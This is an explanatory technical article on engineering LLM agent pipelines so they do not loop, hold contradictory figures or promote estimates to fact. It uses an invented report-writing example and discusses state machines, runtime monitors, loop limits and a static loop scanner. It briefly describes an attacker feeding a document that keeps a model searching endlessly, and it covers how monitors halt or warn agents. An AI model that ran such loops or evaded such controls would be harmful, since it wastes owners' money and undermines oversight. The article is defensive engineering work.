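# Keeping LLM agent pipelines from looping, drifting and passing on unverified claims

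## What an agent pipeline is and how it goes wrong

A large language model takes text as input and produces text. An agent connects such a model to software that can act on its output, for example by searching the web, reading a file, running a command or paying an invoice. An agent pipeline is a sequence or graph of stages, at least some of which use language models, that together carry out one task, such as processing refunds or writing a market report. These pipelines can fail without leaving a trace in an error log. A run can repeat the same steps without making progress, accumulate contradictory statements, or present a guess from one stage as fact in a later one.

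### The agent cycle

An agent does all its work by repeating one short cycle. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* describes this cycle for Codex, the company's coding agent. The software sends the model a prompt, and the model returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as one to list the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool call, the software executes it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle repeats until the model returns a message without a tool call.

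The number of passes varies widely by task. According to Anthropic's *Agent loop*, part of the documentation for its developer kit, a question about which files exist takes two or three passes, while reworking a login module and updating its tests can take dozens of tool calls. Anthropic counts each pass through the cycle as a "turn", whereas OpenAI writes that a single turn can include hundreds of tool calls. A limit of twenty turns is therefore fairly strict under Anthropic's definition but hardly a limit under OpenAI's.

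The model retains nothing of the run between calls. GitHub's *The agent loop*, part of the documentation for its command-line coding agent, explains that on each call the model sees the whole conversation, including every earlier tool call and result. By the thirtieth pass, a guess from the third looks like any other line of text. The history keeps growing, but a model can process only a limited amount of text in one call, known as its context window. The software has to keep the prompt within that window, and if it does so by summarising, the summary can keep a number but lose the word "estimated" that came with it.

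The cycle normally ends only when the model stops asking for tools, and nothing in the cycle as described forces it to stop. Developers can intervene from outside the cycle with Anthropic's hooks, which are functions that intercept, modify or block a tool call before it runs.

### From agents to pipelines

*Formalizing the Safety, Security, and Functional Properties of Agentic AI Systems* (Allegrini, Shreekumar and Celik, 2025) gives the example of an automated financial planner. A user asks it to create a budget and invest $1,000. A host agent splits the request into subtasks. One agent gathers market data, another calculates the risk, and a third executes the investment. *Automated Safety Analysis for Agentic Workflows* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines such systems more broadly, as programs that combine model calls, external tools and control logic. The control logic is ordinary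 code that decides which stage runs next.

A *stage* is one unit of work in the pipeline, with an input, an output and a condition for finishing. A *handoff* passes a result from one stage or agent to the next. The *state* of a run is everything recorded about it that determines what may happen next: its position, results, claims, counters and effects on outside systems. A *transition* is a change from one state to another.

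The last two terms come from older work on programs in general. *Proving Liveness Properties of Concurrent Programs* (Owicki and Lamport, 1982) describes a program's state as the value of every variable plus the set of actions that could come next, and an execution as a sequence of states in which one indivisible action leads from each state to the next. A pipeline's state must also include effects outside the program, such as an email that has been sent, even if no variable records them. Pipelines also involve chance. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) models an agent as a stochastic system, so the same state can lead to different next states on different runs.

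*A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (Lamport, 2024) points out that what a program does at any point depends only on its current state, not on what happened in the past. So if a reviewer has already rejected a paragraph five times and no counter or log in the state records this, the control logic treats the sixth rejection exactly like the first.

A *claim* is a statement in the pipeline's output or memory that can be true or false, such as "Operating costs were $48 million." An instruction such as "shorten the introduction" is not a claim. *Promotion* means changing a claim's status from unverified to one that later stages may rely on. If a pipeline keeps no record of status, a claim is promoted by default as soon as a later stage uses it as if someone had checked it.

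### An invented example: the Norvane report

The pipeline in this example is invented, as are the company and all the figures. Its task is to write a short report on the 2025 costs of Norvane, a kitchen equipment maker. Four agents work on it. The researcher collects figures from documents and stores them in a memory that all four can read. The analyst compares the figures and computes new ones. The writer drafts the report. The reviewer either accepts the draft, which ends the run, or rejects it with a comment, which sends it back to the writer.

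The first thing to go wrong is a loop. In the draft, energy costs "rose sharply", which the reviewer rejects as vague. The writer changes it to "rose 9 per cent", and the reviewer rejects that because no source supports the figure. The writer restores "rose sharply" to address this, and the reviewer again rejects it as vague. Both comments are fair, but the writer can't satisfy both without a source. Only the researcher could find one, and the draft never goes back to the researcher. This is a *livelock*, in which the agents keep responding to one another but the task does not advance.

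Meanwhile, the memory now holds two conflicting figures. The researcher found operating costs of $48 million in Norvane's annual report and stored the figure. Twenty tool calls later, it found $53 million in a trade magazine and stored that as a separate entry. The analyst computes the cost per unit from the $48 million, and the writer opens the report with the $53 million. One figure may be wrong, or both may be right if the magazine's figure includes a factory closure that the annual report lists separately, but nothing in the memory indicates which.

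The third failure is an unverified promotion. Norvane does not publish its logistics costs. The analyst assumes that the company, like its competitors, spends about 12 per cent of its operating costs on logistics, applies that to the $48 million and estimates "probably around $6 million". The handoff to the writer is a form with one numeric field per cost category and no place for "probably". The writer receives a 6 in the logistics field and writes "Norvane spent $6 million on logistics in 2025", although no agent has judged the estimate good enough to print.

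Allegrini and colleagues describe failures similar to the first and third. In one, agent A delegates a task to agent B, which delegates it back to A. In the other, a reporting agent queries a database before another agent has confirmed the data, so the report rests on incomplete or unverified information. They reason from the design of the communication protocols and do not report observed runs, so their cases show that such failures are possible but not how common they are.

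### Why ordinary error handling misses all three

Conventional error handling starts only after a signal of failure, such as an exception (a program interrupting itself to report a failure), an error code from a server, a step exceeding its time limit, or an output that does not fit the required format. The software then retries the step or stops.

The Norvane run produces no such signal. A rejection is a valid output for a reviewer, and each redraft arrives promptly and in the right format. The second cost figure goes into memory as a normal write. The logistics field requires a number, so it accepts 6. Every step succeeds, so there is nothing to retry, and a dashboard that counts failed calls shows zero throughout.

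Tools made for language models close part of this gap. *Agentproof* (2026), which presents a checker for workflow graphs, reviews several that run when a model produces output or calls a tool: NeMo Guardrails filters outputs and controls topics, Guardrails AI validates format, toxicity and factual consistency, and LlamaGuard classifies unsafe content. A consistency validator might well catch the logistics figure if it has something to compare it with. It won't catch the loop if it checks one draft at a time, because neither "rose sharply" nor "rose 9 per cent" is objectionable content.

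Another approach is to check a pipeline's structure before running it. *Agentproof* looks for unreachable exits, dead-end branches and missing human approval steps. A runtime tool would find these faults only if a test happened to follow the defective path. Chen and colleagues' analyser, APSIS, represents a workflow as a graph of steps, data dependencies and shared state. On their benchmark, 91 per cent of its reports were real bugs, and it caught 84 per cent of the bugs present. It also found 36 previously unknown bugs in real-world workflows, which is good evidence that structural faults are worth checking for.

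However, Norvane's graph would pass a check for unreachable exits, because the reviewer can end the run by accepting the draft. In this run, the reviewer never does. As for the contradiction, APSIS records how a shared channel merges simultaneous writes, but the researcher's two writes arrived twenty tool calls apart.

### Safety and liveness

The theory of concurrent programs, in which several processes run at once, offers a way to sort these failures. In *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, Lamport (1977) separated safety properties, which state that something will not happen, from liveness properties, which state that something must happen. Owicki and Lamport put it as something bad never happening and something good eventually happening. "Safety" in this sense covers any forbidden event, however trivial. In the financial planner of Allegrini and colleagues, one safety property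 is that no investment goes through before the risk calculation has succeeded, and one liveness property is that every request eventually gets a response.

Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, made the distinction exact. They treat a run σ as an infinite sequence of states (a run that ends repeats its last state forever) and a property P as a set of runs. Write σ[i] for the first i states of σ, and αβ for a finite beginning α followed by a continuation β. Then:

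- P is a safety property if, for every run σ outside P, there is some i such that σ[i]β is outside P for every β.
- P is a liveness property if, for every finite beginning α, there is some β such that αβ is in P.

When a run violates a safety property, it does so at an identifiable point, and nothing that happens later can undo the violation. No finite beginning of a run can violate a liveness property, because the required event could still happen.

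Unverified promotion is a safety violation because it breaks the rule that no unverified claim may enter a draft as fact. The Norvane run breaks this rule when the writer puts the $6 million into the text, and a check at the handoff just before could have prevented it. In the loop, no single rejection can be identified as the error, because the next draft might still pass whether there have been four rejections or four hundred. The loop is also not a deadlock, which Owicki and Lamport count as a safety matter, because a deadlocked program can make no further progress from the state it has reached, while Norvane's writer and reviewer can always act and keep doing so.

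The contradiction can be a safety or a liveness problem, depending on the builder's rule. "Memory never holds two values for the same quantity" is a safety property, and the researcher's second write breaks it. A builder might instead allow conflicts for a while and require that some stage eventually resolve each one, which is a liveness property.

Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. "The pipeline delivers a report in which every figure has a source" combines a safety property, that no figure lacks a source, with a liveness property, that a report eventually appears. Both are needed because a system that does nothing satisfies every safety property, as noted in the newsletter Computer Things. Making an agent safer can also reduce how much it gets done. The ProbGuard monitor of Wang and colleagues estimates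 the probability that an agent will stay out of unsafe states and intervenes when the estimate falls too low. In tests with simulated household agents, re-prompting the model cut unsafe behaviour by 65 per cent, while task completion fell to 80 per cent of its level without a monitor. A stricter setting that halted the agent cut unsafe behaviour by 94 per cent but reduced task completion further.

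Safety and liveness also require different arguments. To prove safety, you show that a rule holds at the start and that no single step can break it. Lamport's example is a buffer with room for a fixed number of messages. It starts empty and no step can overfill it, so it never overflows. A pipeline can apply the same idea at runtime by testing each transition before it takes effect. Liveness needs what Alpern and Schneider call a well-foundedness argument, which in the simplest case means finding a quantity that keeps falling and cannot fall forever. For Norvane, that quantity might be the number of paragraphs still awaiting approval, which stays the same during the loop. Some designs address only one property at a time. The architecture in *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026) checks every state change against global rules and leaves liveness to a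 follow-up paper.

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, showed that a monitor which watches a program's steps as it runs and can only halt it can enforce only safety properties, because it has no access to the program's future steps. In his example of access to a shared resource, such a monitor can't enforce "nobody waits forever", but it can enforce "nobody waits longer than a set number of seconds", because a breach of that rule happens at a definite time. *Bounds* on loops make the same substitution, replacing "the reviewer eventually accepts" with "the reviewer rejects at most five times". The new rule is stricter, so it will cut off some runs that would have succeeded at the seventh attempt, and it doesn't ensure that the report gets written. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* shows that monitors with stronger remedies than halting can also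 enforce some liveness properties. One such remedy would be to send Norvane's draft to the researcher after the second identical rejection, although this guarantees nothing if the source does not exist.

A builder has to start by defining the states and the permitted transitions, because loop limits, repetition detection and progress measures all depend on them. Next, the builder records where each claim came from, checks it at the handoff, and deals with contradictions and drift over long runs. The builder then adds a way to return to an earlier state when a run has failed, and tests that show whether any of these controls work.

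## Defining the states and the permitted transitions

A builder can write a pipeline as a *state machine*, which lists the states a run can be in and the permitted transitions between them. Any other transition is forbidden. Each transition has a *precondition*, which must be true before it takes effect, and a *postcondition*, which must be true afterwards. A *validity check* is the code that tests the precondition. Later stages can assume that the postcondition holds.

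The Norvane pipeline needs four working states, one for each agent, and four in which no agent runs: waiting for a person, accepted, failed and abandoned. The state names show only where the run is, but the conditions for moving between states also refer to the run's figures, comments and counters.

| From | To | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researching | Analysing | Every cost category has a value with a source, or the entry "no source found" | The list of figures has a version number, which the analyst's task names |
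| Analysing | Drafting | Every computed figure names its inputs and has the mark "calculated" or "estimate" | The writer's input contains each figure with its mark |
| Drafting | Reviewing | Every figure in the draft matches an entry in the list | The draft has a new version number |
| Reviewing | Accepted | The reviewer accepted this version, and no estimate appears as fact | The text can no longer change |
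| Reviewing | Drafting | The reviewer rejected the wording, and rejections are below the limit | The rejection counter is one higher |
| Reviewing | Researching | The reviewer rejected a claim for lack of a source, and rejections are below the limit | The counter is one higher, and the researcher's task names the claim |
| Any working state | Waiting for a person | Rejections have reached the limit, or two sources conflict and no rule decides between them | The record holds the question, a deadline and the state to return to |
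| Waiting for a person | The recorded state | A named person answered before the deadline | The record holds the answer and the name |
| Waiting for a person | Abandoned | The person cancelled, or the deadline passed | The record holds the reason |
| Any working state | Failed | A stage used up its retries, or a service it needs stayed unreachable | The record holds the error and the last output |

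A failed run usually needs an engineer, while an abandoned one usually doesn't. If a single label covered both, the failure rate would rise every time an editor cancelled a report.

The row from Reviewing to Researching adds the route that the original pipeline lacked. The reviewer has to pick a reason from a fixed list as well as write a comment, so that code can choose between the two rejection rows. The reviewer may still pick the wrong reason, in which case the counter eventually brings in a person.

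### Checking the table before a run

A verifier can catch some mistakes in a state machine before anything runs. In *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026), a model writes its plan as a graph in which each transition makes at most one tool call. A transition can have a *guard*, a true-or-false condition on the data collected so far. In the paper's example, a customer wants to cancel an airline booking. Policy allows this only within 24 hours of booking and only if the customer has not flown any of the flights. The model's plan looks up the booking, computes its age, and then cancels or refuses. An automated verifier rejects the plan before any tool runs, because no step checks whether the customer has already flown any of the flights.

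The verifier also tests whether the plan can get stuck. Write Σ(s) for everything known about the plan's variables on arrival in state s, and g₁ to gₙ for the guards on the exits from s. For every state that does not end the run, two conditions must hold:

- Σ(s) is satisfiable, so the state is not a dead branch.
- Σ(s) ⇒ g₁ ∨ … ∨ gₙ, so at least one exit is open whatever the values turn out to be.

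In the airline plan, the guards "24 hours or less" and "more than 24 hours" cover every case. In the Norvane table, deleting the row that leads to a person would break the second condition, because no transition would cover a rejection at the limit. Neither condition prevents the endless exchange between writer and reviewer, so the loop still needs a bound.

Such a verifier covers only the rules that someone has written down. He and colleagues had a model draft the rules from policy documents, then went through the policy clause by clause themselves and added the missing rules.

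### The model proposes, code decides

With a state machine, the model's requests are only proposals. *State-Aware Runtime for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a conceptual preprint without experiments, describes a full cycle. The model proposes candidate actions, a simulator or sandbox predicts their consequences, and evaluators rank them and discard the poor ones. Only the runtime, the software that runs the agents, decides which transition to commit, or make part of the official state. It then observes the result, compares it with the prediction and replans.

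In an earlier version of *State-Aware Runtime for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, which has no simulator, the runtime gives the model a limited view of the state, then validates the model's proposal and commits it. The runtime keeps an audit record throughout and uses rollback or compensation if something goes wrong. The preprint argues that stronger models will make fewer invalid proposals but will still need permission limits and durable records, because their actions outlast a single conversation. This is plausible, but the executable runtime and benchmark are still future work.

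For Norvane, the shorter cycle is enough. Suppose the reviewer proposes to accept draft 4. Code finds the row from Reviewing to Accepted and checks that draft 4 is the current version and that it presents no estimate as fact. If the draft passes, code writes the new state and logs the transition. If it fails, the run stays in Reviewing and the reviewer gets the reason.

But if the researcher corrects a figure after the check has passed and before the commit, the pipeline accepts a draft that nobody checked against the new figure. *Epistemic-Probabilistic Model for Guarded Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (2026) therefore requires either that the check and the commit use the same version of the state or that the check be repeated. In this model, a person's approval doesn't override a failed condition either. It can authorise a new action or a change of rule, which then has to pass the check.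 To print the $6 million, an editor would have to present it as an estimate or change the rule.

Effects on the outside world also have to happen in a set order. In *Mnemosyne* (2026), outside effects wait in an outbox until the approved proposal is in an append-only log, so no email can go out for a transition missing from the log. The email may still fail to send, or it may go out while the confirmation gets lost. When a response is missing, *LoopSkill* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a control system for coding agents, looks for a result that belongs to the original request before sending again.

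### A review process with nine states

People in a pipeline need defined transitions too. Seck (2026), in *Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI*, describes a system for decisions such as appeals against a health insurer's refusal to pay for treatment. When a case needs human sign-off, the run stops and enters a review process with nine states:

suspended → pending_review → assigned → under_review → approved, rejected or timed_out → resumed or terminated

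Separate "assigned" and "under_review" states show whether a case is waiting in someone's queue or being worked on. Code checks every requested transition against a table of legal ones, enforces time limits and logs the transition. Each log entry includes a hash (a short value computed from the data) that depends on the entry before it, so later tampering breaks the chain of hashes.

A request to go straight from pending_review to approved raises an IllegalStateTransition error. An approval that arrives after the review has timed out should raise the same error. Without it, a bug or a late message could release a case that nobody had reviewed, and the log would show an ordinary approval.

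Seck's sequence, as written, allows any of the three outcomes (approved, rejected or timed_out) to come before either ending (resumed or terminated), so a builder who copies it has to decide which pairs are legal. Approved should lead to resumed, and rejected to terminated. If timed_out could also lead to resumed, the pipeline could continue without the reviewer's approval.

Seck also uses code instead of the model to choose some transitions in the main pipeline. After the model writes a decision, code forces a step that argues against it. If the decision survives, code forces a governance step that sets the level of human review, and then the run ends. The model chooses many other transitions, guided by a table of legal next steps in its prompt. This is weaker protection because the model can ignore the table but can't skip a step that code forces.

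The evidence for the design is thin. Seck tested it on eleven insurance appeals, picked to expose the failures the design targets, and reports 10 correct decisions, compared with 6 and 5 for two prompting methods. The marks in the paper's results table add up to 9, 5 and 4. The system sent both of its errors to a person before they took effect, but according to the same table it sent seven of the eleven cases to a person. Seven cases picked at random would have included both errors about 38 per cent of the time.

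### Three kinds of check

A *structural* check tests form, such as required fields, data types and permitted values. *Structured State Management for Agentic Data Pipelines* (Asthana, DeLuca and Patel, 2026) describes a pipeline that checks each stage's output against a schema, a formal description of its format, before saving it. If the output doesn't fit, the stage runs again with the error message added to its input. When the retries run out, a person receives the name of the stage, its last output and the error. In the paper's tests, such failures occurred in 2 of 100 stage executions on one task and none of 40 on the other.

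A structural check shows that the next stage can read the output. The 6 in Norvane's logistics field passed one. A required field labeling the number "calculated" or "estimate" would have forced the analyst to choose, but the schema can't verify that the choice is honest. Even strict structural checks have this limit. Zhao and colleagues' software compares hashes to confirm that a review concerns exactly the current patch. This catches a review of an older version, but it doesn't show that the patch works.

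A *factual* check compares the output with something outside the model's text, for example by querying a database, rerunning a test or repeating a calculation. It establishes only the fact it tests. Twelve per cent of $48 million is $5.76 million, so a recalculation would confirm the analyst's "around $6 million" but would not test the assumed 12 per cent.

In a *judged* check, another model decides the result. *World State Generator* (2026) builds on a runtime in which an agent names a state of the world it intends to reach, and a validator model compares that state with a recorded observation. If the validator finds that the state does not hold, the runtime keeps the observation next to the failed state for use in replanning. Judged checks can handle questions that code cannot, such as whether "rose sharply" is too vague. But a pass shows only that a particular model passed the draft given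 particular evidence, and the same model might fail the same draft on a later run.

The log should therefore record which kind of check a transition passed. Seck separates the kinds by computing some signals directly, such as the share of required sources that returned data, and giving the model's ratings of its own reasoning a weight of only 40 per cent. It makes sense to run structural checks first, because they take little compute, and to use a judge only for what code can't settle. A later section covers checks on individual claims.

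### Predicting an unsafe state

Each of these checks covers only one transition, so a run can pass them all and still be likely to go wrong later. The ProbGuard monitor of Wang and colleagues uses earlier runs to estimate this risk. One of their examples is a household agent that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on.

The monitor reduces each moment of a run to the answers to a few yes-or-no questions: whether the stove is on, whether the agent is in the kitchen and whether the time limit has passed. Three questions give at most eight abstract states, and the builder removes impossible ones. The monitor then counts how often recorded runs went from each state to each other state. In the example, 31 of 184 transitions from "stove off, agent in kitchen" led to "stove on", or 16.85 per cent. A permitted transition may happen to be missing from the recordings,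 so the method adds one to each count:

P(sⱼ | sᵢ) = (nᵢⱼ + 1) / (nᵢ + kᵢ)

Here nᵢⱼ is the number of recorded transitions from state sᵢ to state sⱼ, nᵢ is the number of recorded transitions out of sᵢ, and kᵢ is the number of permitted transitions out of sᵢ. Forbidden transitions get a probability of zero. The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the current one.

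During a run, the monitor uses the chain to compute the probability of staying safe and intervenes if it falls below a threshold θ. With θ at 0.9, a probability of 0.86 triggers an intervention. The monitor either stops the run or adds to the prompt a warning that states the rule at risk, the current state and the evidence. A higher θ makes the monitor stricter.

Wang and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o-mini on simulated household tasks, using 30 recorded runs per task to build each chain.

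| Intervention | θ | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Stop | 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Stop | 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| Stop | 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Warn | 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

Without a monitor, nearly every run was either unsafe or complete. At the strictest stop setting, about 87 per cent of runs were neither, so the monitor improved safety mostly by ending runs, including many that would have finished without harm. With warnings, about one run in seven was still unsafe.

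Wang and colleagues measured false alarms only in a driving simulator whose control software does not use a language model. At a threshold of θ = 0.3, the monitor raised no false alarms on safe drives and warned of every violation in advance, but the lead time ranged from 0.01 to 15.84 seconds. At 0.5 it flagged 75 per cent of safe drives, and at 0.7 all of them. A threshold chosen for one task should be tested on safe runs before it is used for another.

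Thirty recordings are also too few for the formal guarantee that Wang and colleagues derive. The household chains would need between 530 and about 100,000 recordings for 95 per cent confidence that the error is at most 0.1. More recordings would not make up for poorly chosen questions. A monitor for Norvane that checked only whether a draft was under review and whether it contained an unsourced figure would report the same risk after the first rejection as after the fifth.

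### The cost on open-ended tasks

Fixed transitions suit tasks whose steps are known in advance. When fixing a bug, though, a programmer often learns what to do next only from the last attempt. Zhao and colleagues tested tight control on such tasks. In their system, only one component may change the official state, and each transition needs matching identifiers for the task, the patch and the report, among others. With 30 minutes per task, agents under this system solved 7 of 19 programming tasks. A simpler arrangement with an independent reviewer solved 11 of 19, and an ordinary coding agent solved 14 of 20. None of the 19 runs under tight control reached the system's own final state.

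The study provides little evidence about the size of the gap. Zhao and colleagues cut the experiment from 140 runs to 60 after seeing interim results, and the comparison of the two stricter arrangements gave p = 0.125. But a control system that never finished within the time limit has a serious liveness problem. Zhao and colleagues suggest moving the protocol work, such as adapting requests to the required form, from the model into ordinary code.

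The results of He and colleagues suggest the opposite. On 207 tasks, all runs kept to the rules because a monitor blocks any call that would break one. Task success averaged 1.7 times that of the best alternative, probably because a blocked agent can consult its plan for another way forward. The agent may also depart from the plan as long as it breaks no rule. However, these plans draw on written procedures, such as an airline's cancellation policy, and most bugs have no such procedure.

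It seems best to control the transitions that have consequences and leave the work within each state unrestricted. Norvane's researcher can search in any order, because the table only restricts when the researcher may hand over its figures.

Splitting a task into stages uses more tokens (the units of text that models process). Asthana and colleagues found that a five-stage pipeline used 2,716 tokens on average and a single prompt used 904, and both got the right answer in all ten runs. After a failure in the third stage, retrying that stage alone took 436 tokens, compared with 904 for repeating the single prompt. With failures this rare, that saving can't make up for the extra 1,800 tokens on every run. The better reason to split a task is that code or a person can inspect the work between stages and stop the pipeline there.

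### Where Bloomberg drew the line

Engineers at Bloomberg had to draw this boundary for thousands of code repositories. Corchero, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid LLM–Deterministic Pipelines for Enterprise-Scale Code Migration at Bloomberg*, describe two campaigns, one to move C++ projects to a new build system and one to change how Python programs are packaged. Both use the same five stages:

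1. Code classifies the repository and collects information about it.
2. Code builds the prompt from a template.
3. The model carries out the migration.
4. Code validates the result and, if a check fails, calls the model again with the errors, up to three times.
5. The model writes a description of the change for the team that owns the repository, which decides whether to merge it.

The boundary between model and code moved in both directions during the project. In early experiments a model classified the Python packages, but it could put the same package in different classes on different runs, so the engineers replaced it with a lookup table. As models improved, the engineers dropped some of the code that had analysed dependencies for the model. Validation always stayed with code. Corchero and colleagues sum up their rule as expanding the model's role in generating changes, but not in verifying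 them.

How much the model does depends on how regular the input is. The old C++ build files follow a fixed format, so the model only extracts their contents into a structured form, and templates generate the new files. One class of C++ projects needs no model. The Python packages vary so much that the model writes the migration itself. Only 337 of the 1,880 Python tasks fell into classes with their own templates and validation rules. The rest get a generic prompt, and the owning team is told to treat the result as a starting point. The pipeline can also decline a task, for instance when it can't resolve a dependency. Most of the tasks for which it proposed no change were ones it had deliberately declined.

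Owning teams merged 34.2 per cent of the C++ changes and rejected 8.1 per cent. They merged 10.5 per cent of the Python changes and rejected 21.8 per cent. Corchero and colleagues attribute much of the difference to validation. A C++ change arrives already compiled and tested, whereas a Python package can build, respond to a help command and still fail in production because of a wrong dependency. This supports putting a factual check before the handoff, but the comparison was not controlled, and the C++ campaign also started earlier and had a part-time engineer to support reviews.

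In both campaigns, most changes still had no decision at least two months after the pipeline proposed them (57.7 per cent of the C++ changes and 67.7 per cent of the Python ones). The migrations had no deadline, so these changes waited for a person to decide.

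## Putting a limit on every loop

Three rows of the Norvane table depend on a rejection limit, and a fourth depends on a retry limit. Both limits are bounds, because code counts the rejections and retries and stops the loop whatever the models output. The reviewer's acceptance also ends the loop, but it isn't a bound, because it depends on a model's output and may never come.

### What to count

A builder can limit turns, retries, time, tokens or money. Each choice leaves something uncounted.

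| Bound | What it counts | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Turns or steps | Passes through a loop | One pass can contain many tool calls, and later passes cost more than early ones |
| Retries | Failed attempts at one operation | A loop in which every call succeeds never uses a retry |
| Wall-clock time | Time since the start | A fast loop can do a lot of damage before the deadline, and a slow service can use up a healthy run's time |
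| Tokens | Text that models read and write | Tool charges and outside effects don't count |
| Money | Charges from models and tools | Some charges arrive late, and a cheap loop can still send a thousand emails |

No call fails in the Norvane loop, so a retry limit would never stop it. A turn limit would, but the number of turns is a poor guide to cost, because the model receives the whole conversation again on every call. If the first call sends b tokens and each turn adds k more, then n turns send this many tokens in total:

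b·n + k·n(n − 1)/2

With b = 5,000 and k = 2,000, a 20-turn run sends a total of 480,000 input tokens and a 40-turn run sends 1.76 million. Doubling the turn limit multiplies the input by about 3.7, unless the software shortens the history.

A deadline checked only between model calls can't interrupt a call that hangs, so each call also needs its own timeout.

### The accounting agent

An agent stuck in a loop can quickly run up a large bill. Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report by Google's security consultancy, includes a case in which this happened to an accounting agent. According to Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026), the agent made more than 15,000 expensive API calls (requests to other software) in less than an hour. It ran up about $50,000 in cloud charges and disrupted live business transactions, with no attacker involved.

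That is at least four calls a second, at about $3.30 each. A one-hour time limit would not have stopped the agent. At an even rate, a limit of 200 calls would have stopped it in under a minute, after about $670. A script that compared spending with a budget every five minutes could have missed more than $4,000 of spending between checks, so the check has to come before each call. Help Net Security doesn't report what limits the agent had, so it is unclear whether it had no limit or had one that didn't cover the loop. Many companies may have no limits. Cognizant (2026), a consultancy that sells cost controls for AI, surveyed 250 finance managers, and only 32 per cent reported automatic loop breakers.

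### Limits in the main frameworks

The common agent frameworks all limit repetition, but they count different things. LangGraph, LangChain's library for running agents as graphs, counts *super-steps*. Nodes that run in parallel share one super-step, and nodes that run one after another use one each. LangChain's *Graph API overview* for JavaScript gives a default limit of 25, after which LangGraph raises an error. LangChain's *RECURSION_LIMIT_FLOOR* gives the same default for Python. Defaults can change between versions, so setting the limit explicitly is safer.

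One super-step can include several parallel tool calls, so a run can make more calls than its super-step limit. In *What does recursionLimit actually count in createAgent?*, a thread on LangChain's forum, a developer called nirgi reported a run with 17 model calls and 60 tool calls that stayed under a limit of 50. Another user explained that the tool calls had run in about 16 batches of parallel calls, so the run took roughly 33 to 35 super-steps.

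Some of LangChain's hooks also use super-steps. Let R be the super-step limit, o the number of hooks that run once at the start or end of the run, and h the number that run before or after every model call. By the count in that reply, the largest number of model calls is (R − o) / (h + 2), rounded down. A limit of 50 allows 25 model calls without hooks, but only 16 with one hook at the start and one before each model call. A developer who adds those two hooks for logging therefore cuts the number of model calls allowed by about a third without changing the limit. The same reply recommends setting separate limits on model calls and tool calls, based on what the product needs, and keeping the super-step limit far above them as a backstop.

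The OpenAI Agents SDK counts passes through the agent cycle. According to OpenAI's *Running agents*, a tool call or a handoff to another agent starts another pass, and the SDK raises an error if the count exceeds max_turns. Tessl's *core agents*, a third-party copy of the SDK reference, lists the default as 10 in version 0.6.0.

*When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) notes that CrewAI has an iteration cap called max_iter, and that AutoGen, a Microsoft framework for conversations between agents, has max_turns. AutoGen also lets a developer end a conversation when a message passes a test, for example when an agent writes a closing phrase. That test doesn't guarantee that the conversation will end, because the agent may never write the phrase.

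Reaching a limit doesn't show whether a graph is faulty. LangChain's help page for the error, *GRAPH_RECURSION_LIMIT*, says an infinite loop is often the cause, but complex graphs can hit the default limit naturally. It shows how to raise the limit to 1,000, which suits a complex graph but lets a faulty one run forty times as long.

Resuming a run can also defeat the limit. LangGraph's limit applies to one run, so if the program saves checkpoints, the caller can catch the error and continue from the last checkpoint with a new allowance. Code that does this automatically can loop forever. The number of resumptions therefore needs its own limit, and the counter must be stored in the saved state. It can't be one of LangGraph's "untracked" values, because those reset on resume.

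### Loops that no bound covers

A framework's limit helps only if it applies to the loop that repeats. Hou and colleagues define an *infinite agentic loop* as a failure in which a feedback path keeps triggering costly or state-growing actions without an effective limit. A feedback path is any route by which the result of one pass leads to another, such as a loop in the code, a retry, a cycle in a workflow graph or two agents that delegate to each other. An infinite agentic loop may still end on most runs, but nothing guarantees that it will.

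Their main example comes from Bisheng, an open-source project, in code that handles requests to models from the company Moonshot:

1. Code sends the message history to the model.
2. The model's response includes a finish reason, a label for why the model stopped writing.
3. If the model asked for a web search, code adds the request and a tool message to the history.
4. If the finish reason is "tool_calls", code goes back to step 1.

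The model's finish reason therefore controls the loop. No counter or timeout limits the number of passes, and each search makes the next call longer. If the model requests any other tool, the code exits only the inner loop over the tool calls. The finish reason is still "tool_calls", so the model gets the same history again. An attacker could exploit this without access to the code by supplying a document that keeps the model searching.

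Hou and colleagues' tool, IAL-Scan, searches Python programs for such loops without running them. It extracts the same kinds of facts from every program: what controls each repetition, which calls are costly, which updates make the state grow, and where the exits and limits are. Built-in descriptions of eight frameworks supply links that the code doesn't show directly, such as when a program registers a tool in one file and the framework calls it much later.

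IAL-Scan turns these facts into a graph whose nodes are loops, model and tool calls, state updates and the functions that contain them. Edges show which nodes can lead to which. It then finds *strongly connected components*, which are groups of nodes in which every node can reach every other. It leaves out exits and limits at this point because they concern how a repetition might stop. A group remains a candidate if the program can reach it from an entry point and it contains an agent action, a costly call or growing state.

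For each candidate, the tool identifies the condition for continuing and what that condition depends on, such as a model's output, a tool's result or an exception. It then checks whether a limit applies to that condition, to the part of the program it runs in, or to the whole feedback path. For example, if Norvane's writer is limited to 20 turns per draft, each draft ends, but the reviewer can still ask for another one forever, so IAL-Scan would not count the writer's limit as covering the review loop.

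Finally, a language model (GPT-5.5 by default) discards candidates that look harmless. It can't add any, and the tool accepts a reason for discarding one only if the code supports it.

Hou and colleagues ran IAL-Scan on 6,549 agent application repositories containing about 33 million lines of Python. The tool reported 74 loops. Two researchers independently read the code for each report and, after discussion, confirmed 68 of the loops in 47 projects.

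| Pattern | Confirmed failures | Projects |
|---|---|---|
| Retries without a bound | 17 | 10 |
| Repeated tool calls without a bound | 16 | 11 |
| Conversation between agents without a turn limit | 14 | 13 |
| Workflow loop without an effective bound | 9 | 8 |
| Messages that re-enter the loop without a bound | 7 | 2 |
| Feedback from a runner, delegation or an evaluator | 5 | 4 |

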